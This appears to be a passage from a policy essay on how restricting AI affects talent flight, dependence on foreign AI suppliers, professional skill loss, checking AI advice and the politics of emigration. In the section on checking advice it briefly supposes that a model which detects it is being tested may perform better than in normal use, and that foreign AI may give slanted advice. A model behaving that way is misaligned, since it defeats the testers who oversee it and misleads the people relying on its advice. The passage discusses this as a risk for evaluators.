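The wealthy people who left California did not take its industry with them. Brin can live in Nevada while Google's engineers and offices stay in California. Unlike a tax on personal fortunes, which gives owners a reason to move house, a society's restrictions on AI companies give owners a reason to move the business.

### How skilled people compare

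Skilled people respond to money too, but those working in their own country respond very little. In *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2016) measured how the number of top 1 percent inventors in several countries changes with the share of pay they keep after tax. When that share rises by 1 percent, the number of native inventors rises by about 0.03 percent and the number of foreign ones by about 1 percent. If a government raised its top tax rate from 40 to 46 percent, these inventors would keep 10 percent less of each extra dollar, and the country would lose about 0.3 percent of the native ones and about 10 percent of the foreign ones.

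A society that restricted AI would therefore lose its foreign experts first, which is a particular danger for AI laboratories that recruit from all over the world. A law that closes a field also takes away the work itself, which may give native researchers a much stronger reason to leave than tax does. The American stem-cell policy was too mild to test this.

Restrictions have influenced where companies build new data centres but have hardly moved existing ones. Developers refused by one county can apply to another, and Johor's data centre capacity grew from almost nothing to more than Singapore's 2021 level in about five years. Billionaires fall between the two. They will change their legal address quickly when billions of dollars depend on it, but rarely to save a few points of income tax.

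Data centres also come back more easily than people do. When Singapore reopened to new ones, companies competed for more capacity than it would allow, and Texas's environmental agency issued a permit for a $24 billion project within days of lifting its freeze. The German university departments that lost scientists after 1933 did not recover as quickly.

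## Whether a society without its own experts can rely on foreign AI

A society that replaces its departed experts with foreign AI needs the supply to last. The supplier might raise its price once the society has no alternative, or stop selling, and the society might not notice if the advice got worse. The harm from any of these would depend largely on how much it would cost the society to do the work with its own people.

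### The price at renewal

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, models a country whose firms hand work to AI agents run by foreign companies. Each sector has a shared stock of domestic skill. People add to it by doing the work, through apprenticeship and what organisations learn, and part of it decays. Next period's stock is

*H*₁ = (1 − *δ*)*H*₀ + *χL*₀,

where *H*₀ is today's stock, *δ* is the share that decays, *L*₀ is the hours people work in the field and *χ* is the skill that an hour adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stock is 100, a tenth of it decays each year and people's work adds 10, so the stock holds steady. If AI takes over half the work, practice adds only 5. The stock falls to 95 after a year and keeps falling towards 50.

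As skill declines, people take longer over the same work, so the home fallback gets dearer. That matters even to buyers who never use it, because supplier and buyer bargain over what AI saves compared with the fallback. Without taxes, the price of a unit of work is

*P* = *sF* + (1 − *s*)*c*,

where *s* is the supplier's share of the saving, *F* is the human cost and *c* is the supplier's own cost. If the supplier's share is 0.3, the human cost is 100 and the supplier's cost is 10, the price is 30 + 7, or 37. If lost skill doubles the human cost to 200, the price at renewal is 67, although the AI is no better and costs no more to run.

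A fall in the supplier's own cost does little to lower the price. If that cost fell from 10 to 1 while the cost of having people do the work doubled, the price would still rise from 37 to about 61. Epoch AI measured steep price falls, but several companies were competing at the time, and competition limits the price. If a rival offers the same work for 45, including the cost of switching, the first supplier cannot charge more than 45, and further loss of skill at home has no effect on the price.

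The buyers in the model know that the price will rise but use AI anyway, because each is too small to affect the shared stock. A hospital that kept its own staff while every other hospital switched would pay 100 now and 200 later, compared with 37 and 67 for the AI. This overstates the problem somewhat, since a real hospital keeps some of what its own staff learn. Skill loss reduces the buyers' saving from AI, but they still pay only 104 over the two periods, compared with 200 if the whole country had gone on doing the work by hand.

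Levy Yeyati's model does not include emigration, but it implies that talent flight raises the price of the foreign AI that is supposed to replace the experts who leave, unless rival suppliers hold it down. Their departure reduces the stock of skill immediately, whereas decay reduces it over time.

### Payments that leave the country

Levy Yeyati is mainly concerned with national income. When an accounting firm serves local customers with foreign AI, part of what they pay goes abroad, and the country must export something to earn that money. Once wages have fallen as low as workers will accept, people who lose work to AI become idle, and spreading foreign AI through local services lowers national income. On Brazilian figures, it also lowers the volume of domestic production, net of what the country pays for AI, if suppliers keep more than about 15 percent of the saving. This holds however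 cheap the AI is to run.

For exporting industries the threshold is about 66 percent, because lower costs let them sell more abroad. Mexico's thresholds are 17 percent for local services and 45 percent for exporting industries. If the supplier's share is 30 percent, as in the price example, both countries would lose from further use of foreign AI in local services but might gain from it in exports.

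These thresholds are calculated from a model rather than from observed effects of AI. The spending and income shares come from national accounts for 2014, before generative AI. Nobody has observed how much of the saving AI suppliers keep, so Levy Yeyati varies it, along with AI's cost and the share of tasks it performs. He warns that the results do not indicate where Brazil or Mexico stands today. The skill-loss part of the model is not based on any estimates. The income result also depends on some workers being idle. With full employment, AI that saves costs raises production, and a rich society that holds back may be closer to that case than Brazil is. Consumers can gain even while national income falls, because local services get cheaper.

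Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, examine how a foreign AI supplier with market power would set its prices. It can charge a usage fee for each unit of work, an access fee for the system, or both, and a monopolist typically charges both. Usage fees raise the cost of everything firms produce with AI, while access fees keep small firms out of the market and leave customers with less choice. If a government capped the price of each legal query, for example, the supplier could recover the money through a higher subscription, so Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a government has to regulate both fees.

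They also identify a "double harm" to displaced workers. Cheap imported AI first takes their jobs and pushes them into other work, where their numbers drive down pay. If AI has taken over the whole job, a moderate rise in its price later doesn't lead firms to hire people again, and only makes the goods the workers buy more expensive. The supplier can keep raising the usage fee until people become the cheaper option, which depends on what the displaced workers could earn elsewhere.

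Athey and Scott Morton present their model as the start of a research agenda, and the model leaves out exports. Its assumption of a single powerful seller did not fit 2026 well, when a buyer could choose between several American and Chinese companies. It would fit a country whose government allowed only one of those companies, or a country that all but one refused to serve.

### When the supplier stops selling

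On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has stronger hacking abilities, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Three days later the US government ordered it to withhold both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that someone had shown officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it considered the problem minor. It switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

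American organisations got access back first. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported a partial release on 26 June, and *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that it covered more than 100 companies and institutions. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief by Harris and Cho for the US Congress.

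The interruption lasted 18 days and probably did foreign users little harm, because Anthropic's older models stayed available and nobody had come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. But the order had nothing to do with the conduct of the countries it affected, and they had no warning. A similar order covering every model, issued after a year of use, would have been far more serious.

Companies have also restricted access to their strongest models without being ordered to. In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 partners because it can find and exploit software flaws. None were Indian at first, and India's software industry association reportedly complained that Indian companies maintain code used all over the world. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including India. Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, is available only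 to organisations that Anthropic has verified, and each one's tier determines which security work it may do, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI announced similar limits in September, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra.

These limits are reasonable precautions against hackers, and they don't affect ordinary accounting, medicine or law. They matter to a society without its own security experts because attackers may get strong tools in other ways. Such a society would also probably have fewer organisations that could pass verification or use the access well.

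A supplier can also refuse particular uses. Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In response, the government told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, and by May it had agreements to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. A small country with one supplier would have had to accept the conditions or do without the AI.

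### What a downloaded model protects

A downloaded open-weight model is the best protection against a cut-off because nobody can recall it. It is also the rival in Levy Yeyati's formula. If running one domestically costs 45 per unit of work, no foreign company can charge more than 45 for work of the same quality.

A downloaded model keeps its current ability but doesn't improve. If a society's best open model is four months behind the frontier when foreign supply ends, it will be 28 months behind two years later. Like the usual lag of open models, this would matter far less for accounting than for defence against hackers, though someone would have to keep giving the model the new tax rules.

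The supply of future open models depends heavily on China, whose companies publish many of the strongest. On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The draft covers the weights of large models, with thresholds that include two trillion parameters or a place among the world's top ten. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the controls would apply to a model of that size only if it was also trained on "important data", which the authorities define by its bearing on national security. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, describes the data and the thresholds as separate grounds for control, which would cover more models. Kimi K3 exceeds two trillion parameters, but the proposal does not cover open technology that is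 already public, and the government promises simpler licensing for open models in future.

The proposal would leave foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites and apps, which a government can cut off within hours, but would require a licence for the kind of access that nobody can revoke. A society worried about supply has more need of the second kind.

It is unclear how strictly Beijing would apply such rules. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, before the rules were final. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. Thorbecke's opinion column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* argues that Beijing isn't stopping the flow now but is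 making clear that it can. Companies have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot weakened the hacking abilities of theirs.

Running a model domestically also takes chips, and most of the best ones need American approval. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS (2026), the US agency that issued the rule, says it wants to stop companies from evading existing restrictions by renting computing in third countries. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), though exporters must report the sales.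 A Brazilian ministry would therefore need a licence to buy the chips for a downloaded model, while an American cloud company could install the same chips in Brazil without one.

Open weights make the loss of foreign AI gradual instead of sudden, if the society already has the hardware and engineers to run them. A prudent government would download each good model as it appeared and buy spare chips before it needed them. Having rival suppliers also protects a society less than it seems to, because most of them come from two countries, and both governments moved to limit foreign access within about five months.

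### Professionals who stop practising

Levy Yeyati assumes that skill decays without use. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) cites studies that support part of this. Access to AI slowed learning among software developers and impaired it in schools, and physicians who relied on AI assistance did worse at diagnosis. These studies followed individuals over fairly short periods. A whole profession's skill could decline faster, because trainees never acquire it, or more slowly, because some people will always prefer to do the work themselves.

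In Cai's model, the decline could become permanent. Workers learn quickly from doing tasks themselves and slowly from delegating them. Someone who delegates heavily for several years loses so much skill that rebuilding it would take longer than the rest of her career, so she keeps delegating. People who start with more skill find it worthwhile to keep practising. The profession splits into a skilled group and a group that depends entirely on AI, and if every new worker starts with little skill, most end up dependent. This result holds even if moderate AI use speeds up learning, as long as full delegation slows it.

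In simulations based on American wage patterns before AI, workers end up using AI for 73 to 88 percent of their work, depending on how skilled newcomers are. A planner who cared about everybody's long-run welfare would have them use it for about 40 percent. The planner would not try to rebuild the skills of the least skilled workers, because the losses would outweigh the gains.

The long-run gain from this correction is worth 7 to 12 percent of lifetime welfare, but falls to between 0.3 and 1.5 percent after subtracting the output lost while workers rebuild their skills. The case for preserving skills is therefore much stronger than the case for restoring them once they are lost.

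Much of Cai's gain comes from AI learning from the data that skilled workers generate. A small country that buys foreign AI gets a model trained on the whole world's work, so its own loss of skill would hardly affect the model's quality. Its reason to preserve skill is to have its own experts to fall back on. Keeping AI out of a profession preserves that skill automatically, as long as the professionals don't leave, which is one advantage of this otherwise costly restraint.

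### Checking advice without expertise

In the Kenyan clinics, people with limited training often accepted harmful advice from the AI and ignored sound warnings, even with the patient in front of them. An official with no medical training and no patient to examine would presumably do worse.

People without expertise can still test an AI on cases with known answers. A health ministry with no radiologists could give it 300 old scans for which surgery later confirmed the diagnosis, and a clerk could mark the results. By a standard statistical rule, if the AI makes no mistakes on *n* cases, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate on similar cases is below 3/*n*, or 1 percent for 300 scans. The ministry would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model. The method doesn't work where outcomes take decades to appear or were never recorded, and a model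 that detected that it was being tested might perform better than it does in normal use.

Slanted advice is harder to detect than wrong advice, because each answer may be defensible by itself. Suppose a ministry asks a foreign AI which of two vaccines to buy. An official can swap the manufacturers' names in the question and see whether the recommendation follows the name or the evidence. This takes no medical knowledge and would catch a crude bias. It would not reveal that the AI had left out a third vaccine, because the official would have to know about that vaccine to notice. Owning the model's weights lets the ministry run as many tests as it likes in private, but it doesn't solve this problem, because nobody can yet reliably detect a slant by inspecting the weights.

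A society without its own experts can use a second AI to check the first, but the check is weaker if the two share blind spots, as Catalini and colleagues warn. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI gives wrong advice in 5 cases out of 100, and that a second one catches four fifths of the mistakes. Only one wrong answer gets through. If the two were trained on similar material and neither can recognise half of the mistakes, the second catches four fifths of the other half, which is 2, and lets 3 through. A checker from a different company, and preferably a different country, should share fewer errors and is unlikely to serve the same commercial or political interests, though both will have been trained on much of the same internet text.

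The checker will also object to some sound advice. If it wrongly challenges a tenth of the 95 sound answers, it raises 9.5 false alarms alongside the 4 mistakes it catches when the errors are independent. Somebody has to settle these 13 or 14 disputes, about 70 percent of which are false alarms. A third AI could vote, but the vote would not catch errors that all three share. With these numbers, an expert must still see about 14 cases, down from 100 without a second AI.

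Better models would make fewer mistakes and raise fewer false alarms, and at some point it would be unreasonable to insist that a less accurate person check their work. Conflicts of interest would remain, because making an AI more capable does not make it more loyal to its foreign customers. A society would still want someone at home who could judge whether advice on trade, defence or AI suppliers served its own interests.

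Governments have begun to set up institutes for such testing, but these also need access to the models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the White House asked both companies not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but it did not receive Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to certain American organisations. If one of the best-equipped testers outside the United States can be denied a model, a country with no such institute can't expect to inspect many models before its hospitals and ministries start using them.

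### How small a core of experts could be

A society that kept all its experts would give up most of the saving from foreign AI, so it has to work out how many it needs. Levy Yeyati's equation for the skill stock allows a rough estimate. In the long run, the stock is proportional to the number of people who practise. The estimate also requires an assumption about how much slower people work as the stock shrinks, because the model does not specify this.

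One candidate is the learning curve from aircraft factories, where each doubling of cumulative output cut the labour needed per plane by about a fifth. If the curve is run in reverse, each halving of the skill stock raises the cost of the work by about 23 percent. The table applies this to the earlier price example, with a supplier's share of 0.3 and a supplier's cost of 10. The last column gives the total of the remaining experts' pay and the price of buying the rest of the work abroad.

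| Experts who remain in practice | Human cost of a unit of work | Foreign price at renewal | Total cost of the country's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | none bought | 100 |
| 50% | 123 | 44 | 76 |
| 25% | 152 | 52 | 69 |
| 10% | 200 | 67 | 74 |
| 5% | 246 | 81 | 84 |

The total is lowest when between a fifth and a quarter of the experts remain. With fewer, the society loses more to the rising foreign price than it saves on salaries. This result depends heavily on how much the human cost is assumed to rise each time the number of experts halves. If it rose by only 7 percent, the cheapest core would be about 6 percent of the original number, and if it doubled, about 70 percent. Nobody seems to have measured this relationship for doctors or toxicologists.

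If another supplier always offered the work at 45, the total would be 63 with a quarter of the experts, 53 with a tenth and 45 with none. Keeping experts would then save no money, and a core of them would serve only as insurance against a cut-off or bad advice.

A core of experts kept as insurance against losing access to foreign AI has to be able to rebuild the profession. If each expert can train one newcomer at a time and training takes five years, the number of experts doubles every five years, ignoring retirements. A quarter of the original experts could then rebuild the profession in ten years, and a tenth could do so in about 17. If AI helped each expert train three newcomers at once, these times would fall to about five and eight years. A society with no experts left would have to recruit its first teachers from abroad.

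During those years the core would have to supervise whatever models the society had downloaded. If two AIs disagreed on 13.5 percent of cases, and settling each disagreement took as long as doing the case from scratch, experts working as fast as before could handle the disputes with 13.5 percent of their former number. But under the learning-curve assumption a smaller profession works more slowly, which raises the figure to about 21 percent.

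About a fifth is therefore a reasonable first guess for fields like drug safety, where mistakes are serious and take years to appear. Translation or routine programming would need far fewer, because users can usually see whether the result works. The core would have to handle complete cases without AI, including routine ones, or the trainees would have nothing to learn from. Hospitals are unlikely to pay for enough of these posts, since each benefits from the shared stock whether or not it contributes, so the government would have to fund or require them.

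A core this small is also easy to lose. If a country with 40 toxicologists kept a fifth of them, it would have eight, and a foreign laboratory could take half of that remaining capacity by hiring four. A society that cut its experts to the number it needs would see less talent flight, because fewer people could leave, but each departure would do much more damage. However, paying eight people well would cost little, and neighbouring countries that also kept only a small core could share a larger group.

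## What skilled people supply besides cognitive work

The case for keeping a small core of experts depends on AI making mistakes or on foreign suppliers having interests of their own. Even if neither were a problem, and AI did every cognitive task as well as the best specialist, emigration could still hurt a society, because skilled people also hold offices, know secrets that rivals want and take part in politics.

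### Who answers for a decision

AI could do most of the thinking involved in limiting a technology, but the law reserves some of the jobs for people. Only people can sit in a parliament. Courts give weight to sworn evidence partly because they can punish a witness who lies. European data protection law lets people ask for a human to reconsider certain automated decisions that seriously affect them.

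Parliaments could change these laws, but the reason for them would remain. An official who wrongly lets a dangerous laboratory stay open can lose her job, her reputation or the next election, and knowing this makes her careful. A court with jurisdiction could fine the company that supplied a faulty model, but voters cannot hold a foreign company to account at an election.

Most of these rules, though, require a person but not an expert. A minister who studied history can sign a closure order on an AI's advice, so a country that lost every virologist could still fill the post. It is less clear whether the public would accept the order. People trust weather forecasts they don't understand because forecasts have a long track record, but advice on preventing a pandemic that has never happened has none. Residents may want to hear from somebody who understands the danger and has to live with the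 result.

This would take few people. As a hypothetical example, suppose a society sends three inspectors to each of its twelve largest data centres for two weeks, twice a year. That is 144 weeks of work a year, which four full-time inspectors could cover if each worked 44 weeks. If a foreign company hired two of them, the other two could finish only about 60 percent of the visits.

AI companies are already hiring such people away from public institutions, a kind of talent flight that can happen within one country. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) describe friends and colleagues leaving Stanford, the University of Texas and other universities for what they call the "Silicon Tower". The two worry that society will lose the expertise to govern what the companies build. Staff at these companies use models months ahead of those available to the public,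 so people outside find it hard to know what they are regulating.

Universities have been losing AI researchers for some time. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* dates the start of a broader shift to 2013, when Geoffrey Hinton sold a start-up from his Toronto laboratory to Google and joined the company with two graduate students. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* cites a study by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin that counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 149 for jobs in industry and 62 to found companies. That is only about 14 a year, but the departures were concentrated in the top computer science departments, which train the most influential students.

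Companies such as Google DeepMind and Meta have let established academics keep part-time university posts and continue teaching. Bari, of New York University, said this had become less common, but other professors had noticed no change, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025).

If only insiders understand the newest systems, a country that trains no frontier models cannot produce its own inspectors, however much it pays them. It would have to recruit people who had worked for the companies abroad, some of whom would still own shares in their former employers. An AI that did every cognitive task well could remove much of this difficulty by explaining the technology to regulators. But that AI would probably come from one of the companies being regulated, so its advice on how strict to be would be hard to trust.

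### The effort to keep Soviet weapons scientists at home

The largest attempt to stop experts from taking dangerous know-how to rivals began after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Western governments feared that impoverished weapons scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran and North Korea. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States and Russia set up programmes to create jobs for these scientists, as well as dismantling weapons. The best known, the International Science and Technology Center, opened in Moscow in 1994 with American, European and Japanese money. It paid for civilian research and eventually supported tens of thousands of people.

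Few of the scientists seem to have sold what they knew. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, reported that tens of thousands had left their laboratories, mostly to work as traders and handymen in Russian cities. Family, language and the difficulty of finding a buyer may have done as much as the programmes to keep them from leaving Russia or selling their knowledge.

In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists to measure what the programmes contributed. About 20 percent said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western assistance were significantly less likely to consider it, while Russian grants made no difference. The finding is encouraging, but scientists who won Western grants may already have been better disposed towards the West.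 Saying they would consider a job is also very different from taking one, as it was for the American stem-cell scientists who preferred permissive states.

In a Lincoln Daily News article (2011), one critic argued that the Moscow centre supported weapons institutes and so had probably undone whatever good it did. Van der Meer, who defended the centre, credited it with building a civilian research community almost from nothing in a country where 85 percent of scientists had once worked in military laboratories.

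A jobs programme meant to keep people from selling secrets can fail even if it works for nearly all of them. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, warned that "one or two 'Klaus Fuchs's' could cause damage". Fuchs was a physicist who gave the Soviet Union secrets from the American atomic bomb project while he was working on it. If 10,000 people know something a rival would pay for, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of selling it in any year, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 63 percent. A programme that cuts each person's chance by nine tenths lowers this to about 10 percent, but the chance of at least one sale over ten years is still 63 percent.

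By the same calculation, a society that keeps only a few experts is less likely to have a leak. With eight specialists, each as likely to sell secrets as before, the chance is less than 0.1% a year.

Experts can also pass on what they know without emigrating, so a country that persuaded all its virologists to stay would still have to watch whom they taught. Parrish and Robinson (2000) found that the problem had increasingly become former Soviet institutes training foreign specialists. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

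A jobs programme for AI researchers would also be much more expensive than one for the Russian scientists, who were poor enough that a modest grant could change their plans. A government that wanted AI researchers to stay and do something else would be bidding against companies that have reportedly offered $250 million to one person.

### What a leak is worth once AI can rediscover the secret

The value of an emigrant's knowledge depends on how much time it saves a rival. If a foreign laboratory needs six years to develop a forbidden technique by itself and two years with an emigrant's help, her departure brings the danger forward by four years. If AI could rediscover the technique in one year, she could save the laboratory a year at most. Her departure would then matter less, but so would forbidding the technique, because the rival could develop it in one year instead of six even if nobody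 emigrated.

Some knowledge is harder to rediscover, such as Soviet weapons designers' knowledge of which designs had worked in test explosions. An AI could propose the same designs, but without the test data it could only predict how they would perform. Biologists also have manual skills, and in Hong's trial, access to AI did not noticeably help beginners finish a sequence of laboratory tasks. Until robots can do such work, a virologist who emigrates still brings a foreign laboratory skills it can't get from an AI model.

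Emigrants also remain valuable for work that AI models refuse to do. If the companies selling the best AI block questions about making viruses more dangerous, a laboratory that wants the answers has to find a person willing to help or run a downloaded model that will. Better safeguards make a willing expert more valuable, so a society that gives up dangerous virology would have to monitor its former virologists for longer.

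AI can also make a single leak much worse. An emigrating chemist takes only the part of her laboratory's knowledge that she remembers, while someone who copies a trained model's weights takes everything the model can do. Even a model the size of Kimi K3 would fit on a portable hard drive. This is a danger for a society that trains a powerful model and then decides to keep it locked away. Grants to keep staff at home would do little to prevent such a leak, since employees could send the file abroad without leaving.

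### Leaving and protesting

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a failing firm, organisation or country. People can leave, which he called "exit", or stay and complain or push for change, which he called "voice". He at first thought of these mainly as alternatives, since people who can easily leave have less reason to protest. If so, emigration protects a policy by removing its opponents. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours freer migration, gives the example of Cuba, where the government relieved political pressure at home by letting people leave in the Mariel boatlift of 1980.

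The events of 1989 in East Germany changed Albert Hirschman's mind about how emigration affects protest. *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) describes how large numbers of people fled to West Germany while others demonstrated in the main cities, and how together they brought down the government. The departures encouraged those who stayed to protest.

Experts are too few to change the result of many votes directly. Suppose a country of 10 million voters supports a limit by 52 percent to 48, and 5,000 researchers who oppose it emigrate. Support rises only to 52.03 percent. The larger effect is that the debate at home loses informed critics of the limit.

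People can interpret departures as a sign that restraint is failing or that it is working. If virologists leave soon after a ban on dangerous experiments, opponents can say that the ban is driving out talent, and supporters can say that it is stopping work people wanted to do. Knowing what the virologists do abroad would be more informative than knowing that they left. If they carry on with the same experiments, the ban has moved the danger elsewhere, but if they take up vaccine research, it may have prevented some of that danger.

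Evidence on how emigration changes politics comes mostly from much larger movements of people. Karadja and Prawitz (2018), in *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, studied Sweden, where a quarter of the population emigrated over sixty years, mainly to the United States. Because places that people leave may differ in other ways from places where they stay, Karadja and Prawitz used a cause of emigration unrelated to politics, the severe frosts of 1864–67, which ruined harvests and set off the first wave. Frost led to more emigration near ports, so they compared its effects in municipalities near a port with its effects in those farther away.

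Swedish municipalities with more emigration had more members in the labour movement from 1900, more strikers in the general strike of 1909 and higher turnout in the elections of 1911 to 1921. They also spent more per person on welfare. Karadja and Prawitz think one reason may be that employers routinely punished people for joining a union, and workers with relatives in America had less to fear because they could leave.

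Per Pettersson-Lidbom disputes the result in a comment also titled *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (2022). He argues that the comparison fails to account for people moving within Sweden and for other differences between municipalities, and that it mismeasures emigration. Karadja and Prawitz had answered an earlier version in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom's "Exit, Voice and Political Change"* (2020), arguing that his own test contradicts his claim about measurement. The Swedish result is therefore suggestive at best. Karadja and Prawitz also cite a study of Italy after the 2008 financial crisis, which found that emigration held back political change.

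Recent European studies find that emigration shifts votes to the right. *Migrants' Missing Votes* (Giesing and Schikora, 2020) shows that Polish counties with high emigration after the country joined the European Union in 2004 gave more of their votes to right-wing parties, partly because emigrants vote less in elections at home. *Emigration and radical right populism* reports that regions across Europe with a net loss of people vote more for the populist radical right, and argues that departures also change the views of those who remain. A summary of the study from MPSA, an association of American political scientists, describes how schools and businesses close, transport and health care come under strain, and people feel that their town has lost standing.

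If a few thousand AI researchers left a large country, not many schools would close. Schools could close if doctors left, or if data centres left a county that depended on their taxes. Foreign AI might keep a clinic's advice available after its doctor emigrated, but residents could still resent losing her and blame the government whose rules drove her away.

Emigrants can also still influence politics from abroad. According to the Cato Institute, Mexicans in the United States helped to end the long rule of Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party. Researchers who left because of a ban could likewise campaign against it from abroad or persuade their new government to press for its repeal, so emigration would not remove all of the ban's critics from the country's politics.

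### Why the threat to leave may stop working

The political scientist Gehlbach built a formal model of Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice. In it, leaders can prevent people from leaving by changing policy, and members who organise can claim part of what the leaders save. Suppose a government would lose $100 million a year if a group of researchers emigrated, but could keep them by relaxing a limit, which it counts as a $30 million cost. Keeping them would save it $70 million, and researchers who organise could bargain for a share of that, perhaps as higher grants.

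If foreign AI can do most of the experts' work, losing them might cost only $20 million. That is less than the $30 million concession, so the government lets them go, and organising gains them nothing. Experts can then no longer force a government to relax a limit by threatening to leave, which makes restraint easier to sustain. But they also lose their leverage on every other subject, as does anyone else whose work AI can do.

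Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply this reasoning to whole populations. Some countries that live off oil or minerals treat their citizens badly because the government's income doesn't depend on people being educated, healthy or productive. Economists call this the resource curse. Drago and Laine argue that the same could happen in any state that gets most of its income from AI. Such a state would earn no return on schools, hospitals or welfare, so it would stop paying for them, and its people would have no other way to support themselves.

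Suppose a year of university costs the state $20,000 per student and raises each graduate's pay by $5,000 a year for 40 years. If the state collects a third of that raise in tax, it gets back about $67,000, ignoring interest. If AI reduces the raise to $500 a year, the state gets back about $6,700, a third of what it spent. A government that cared only about revenue would then close the university and would not mind if graduates emigrated.

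Governments care about other things too, and some countries have escaped the resource curse. *When capital buys intelligence*, an essay on LessWrong, contrasts Equatorial Guinea, where little of the oil money reaches ordinary people, with Norway, which spends its oil income on generous social services. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This suggests voters can make a government spend money on them even if it doesn't need their taxes, provided they firmly control it before the new income arrives.

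Drago and Laine's argument is stronger if political rights themselves depend on economic need. If the Swedish study is right, workers won concessions partly because employers and politicians needed them. A government that needed neither workers nor soldiers could ignore a strike, and might eventually ignore an election. Norway doesn't settle this, because it still needs people to run its hospitals, teach its children and staff its army. No state has yet been able to do without its people, so neither side has a real case to cite.

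The curse may also spare some societies that build no AI and host no data centres. They have no AI industry to live off, so their governments still depend on what residents earn. That changes if a government taxes foreign AI services heavily or owns a large fund of shares in foreign AI companies, two ways to replace the income the society gave up. A fund that pays every resident a yearly dividend by law would be safer than one that pays ministers. Where people still do an essential task, the government depends on them more than before, but only on the few who can do it.

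Residents have reasons to care who leaves even if their government does not. When a government no longer needs residents' work, they rely on courts, elections, newspapers and organisations to protect them. Those institutions depend on people willing to bring a case, publish a leak or stand against a minister. AI could draft the lawsuit, but a person still has to be the plaintiff, and people with skills and foreign contacts are among the most likely to emigrate. If Karadja and Prawitz are right, Swedes who stayed gained from others leaving because the country still needed their labour. Without that need, people who stay would lose allies when others left, without gaining bargaining power.
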